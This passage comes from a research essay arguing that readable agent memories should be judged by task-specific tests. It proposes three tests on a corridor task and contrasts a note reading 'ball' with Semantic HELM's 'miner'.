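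The argument against a standard measure of interpretability is that people read a memory for different reasons. An engineer debugging an agent needs to find false entries, a supervisor needs to predict what the agent will do next, and a user may only want to correct a preference. The best memory for one of them may be poor for another. The metrics that are easiest to standardise are also the least related to these purposes. *STL* (2023) describes this problem in work on formal logic, where many papers claimed that logical specifications make robots interpretable but stopped at generating the formulas. Its study instead asked people to use such formulas to decide whether a robot's plan was valid.

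Task-specific tests are the better guide for someone deciding whether to deploy a readable memory, because they measure the benefit that is supposed to justify the loss in task performance. For research papers, a standard set of tests on a shared task seems more useful than a single number. On the corridor task, three tests would be enough to start with: whether a newcomer can name the first object from the memory, whether they can predict the turn, and whether swapping the stored object makes the agent turn the other way. A note reading "ball" could pass all three, but Semantic HELM's "miner" would almost certainly fail the first, and probably the second until the newcomer had some practice.
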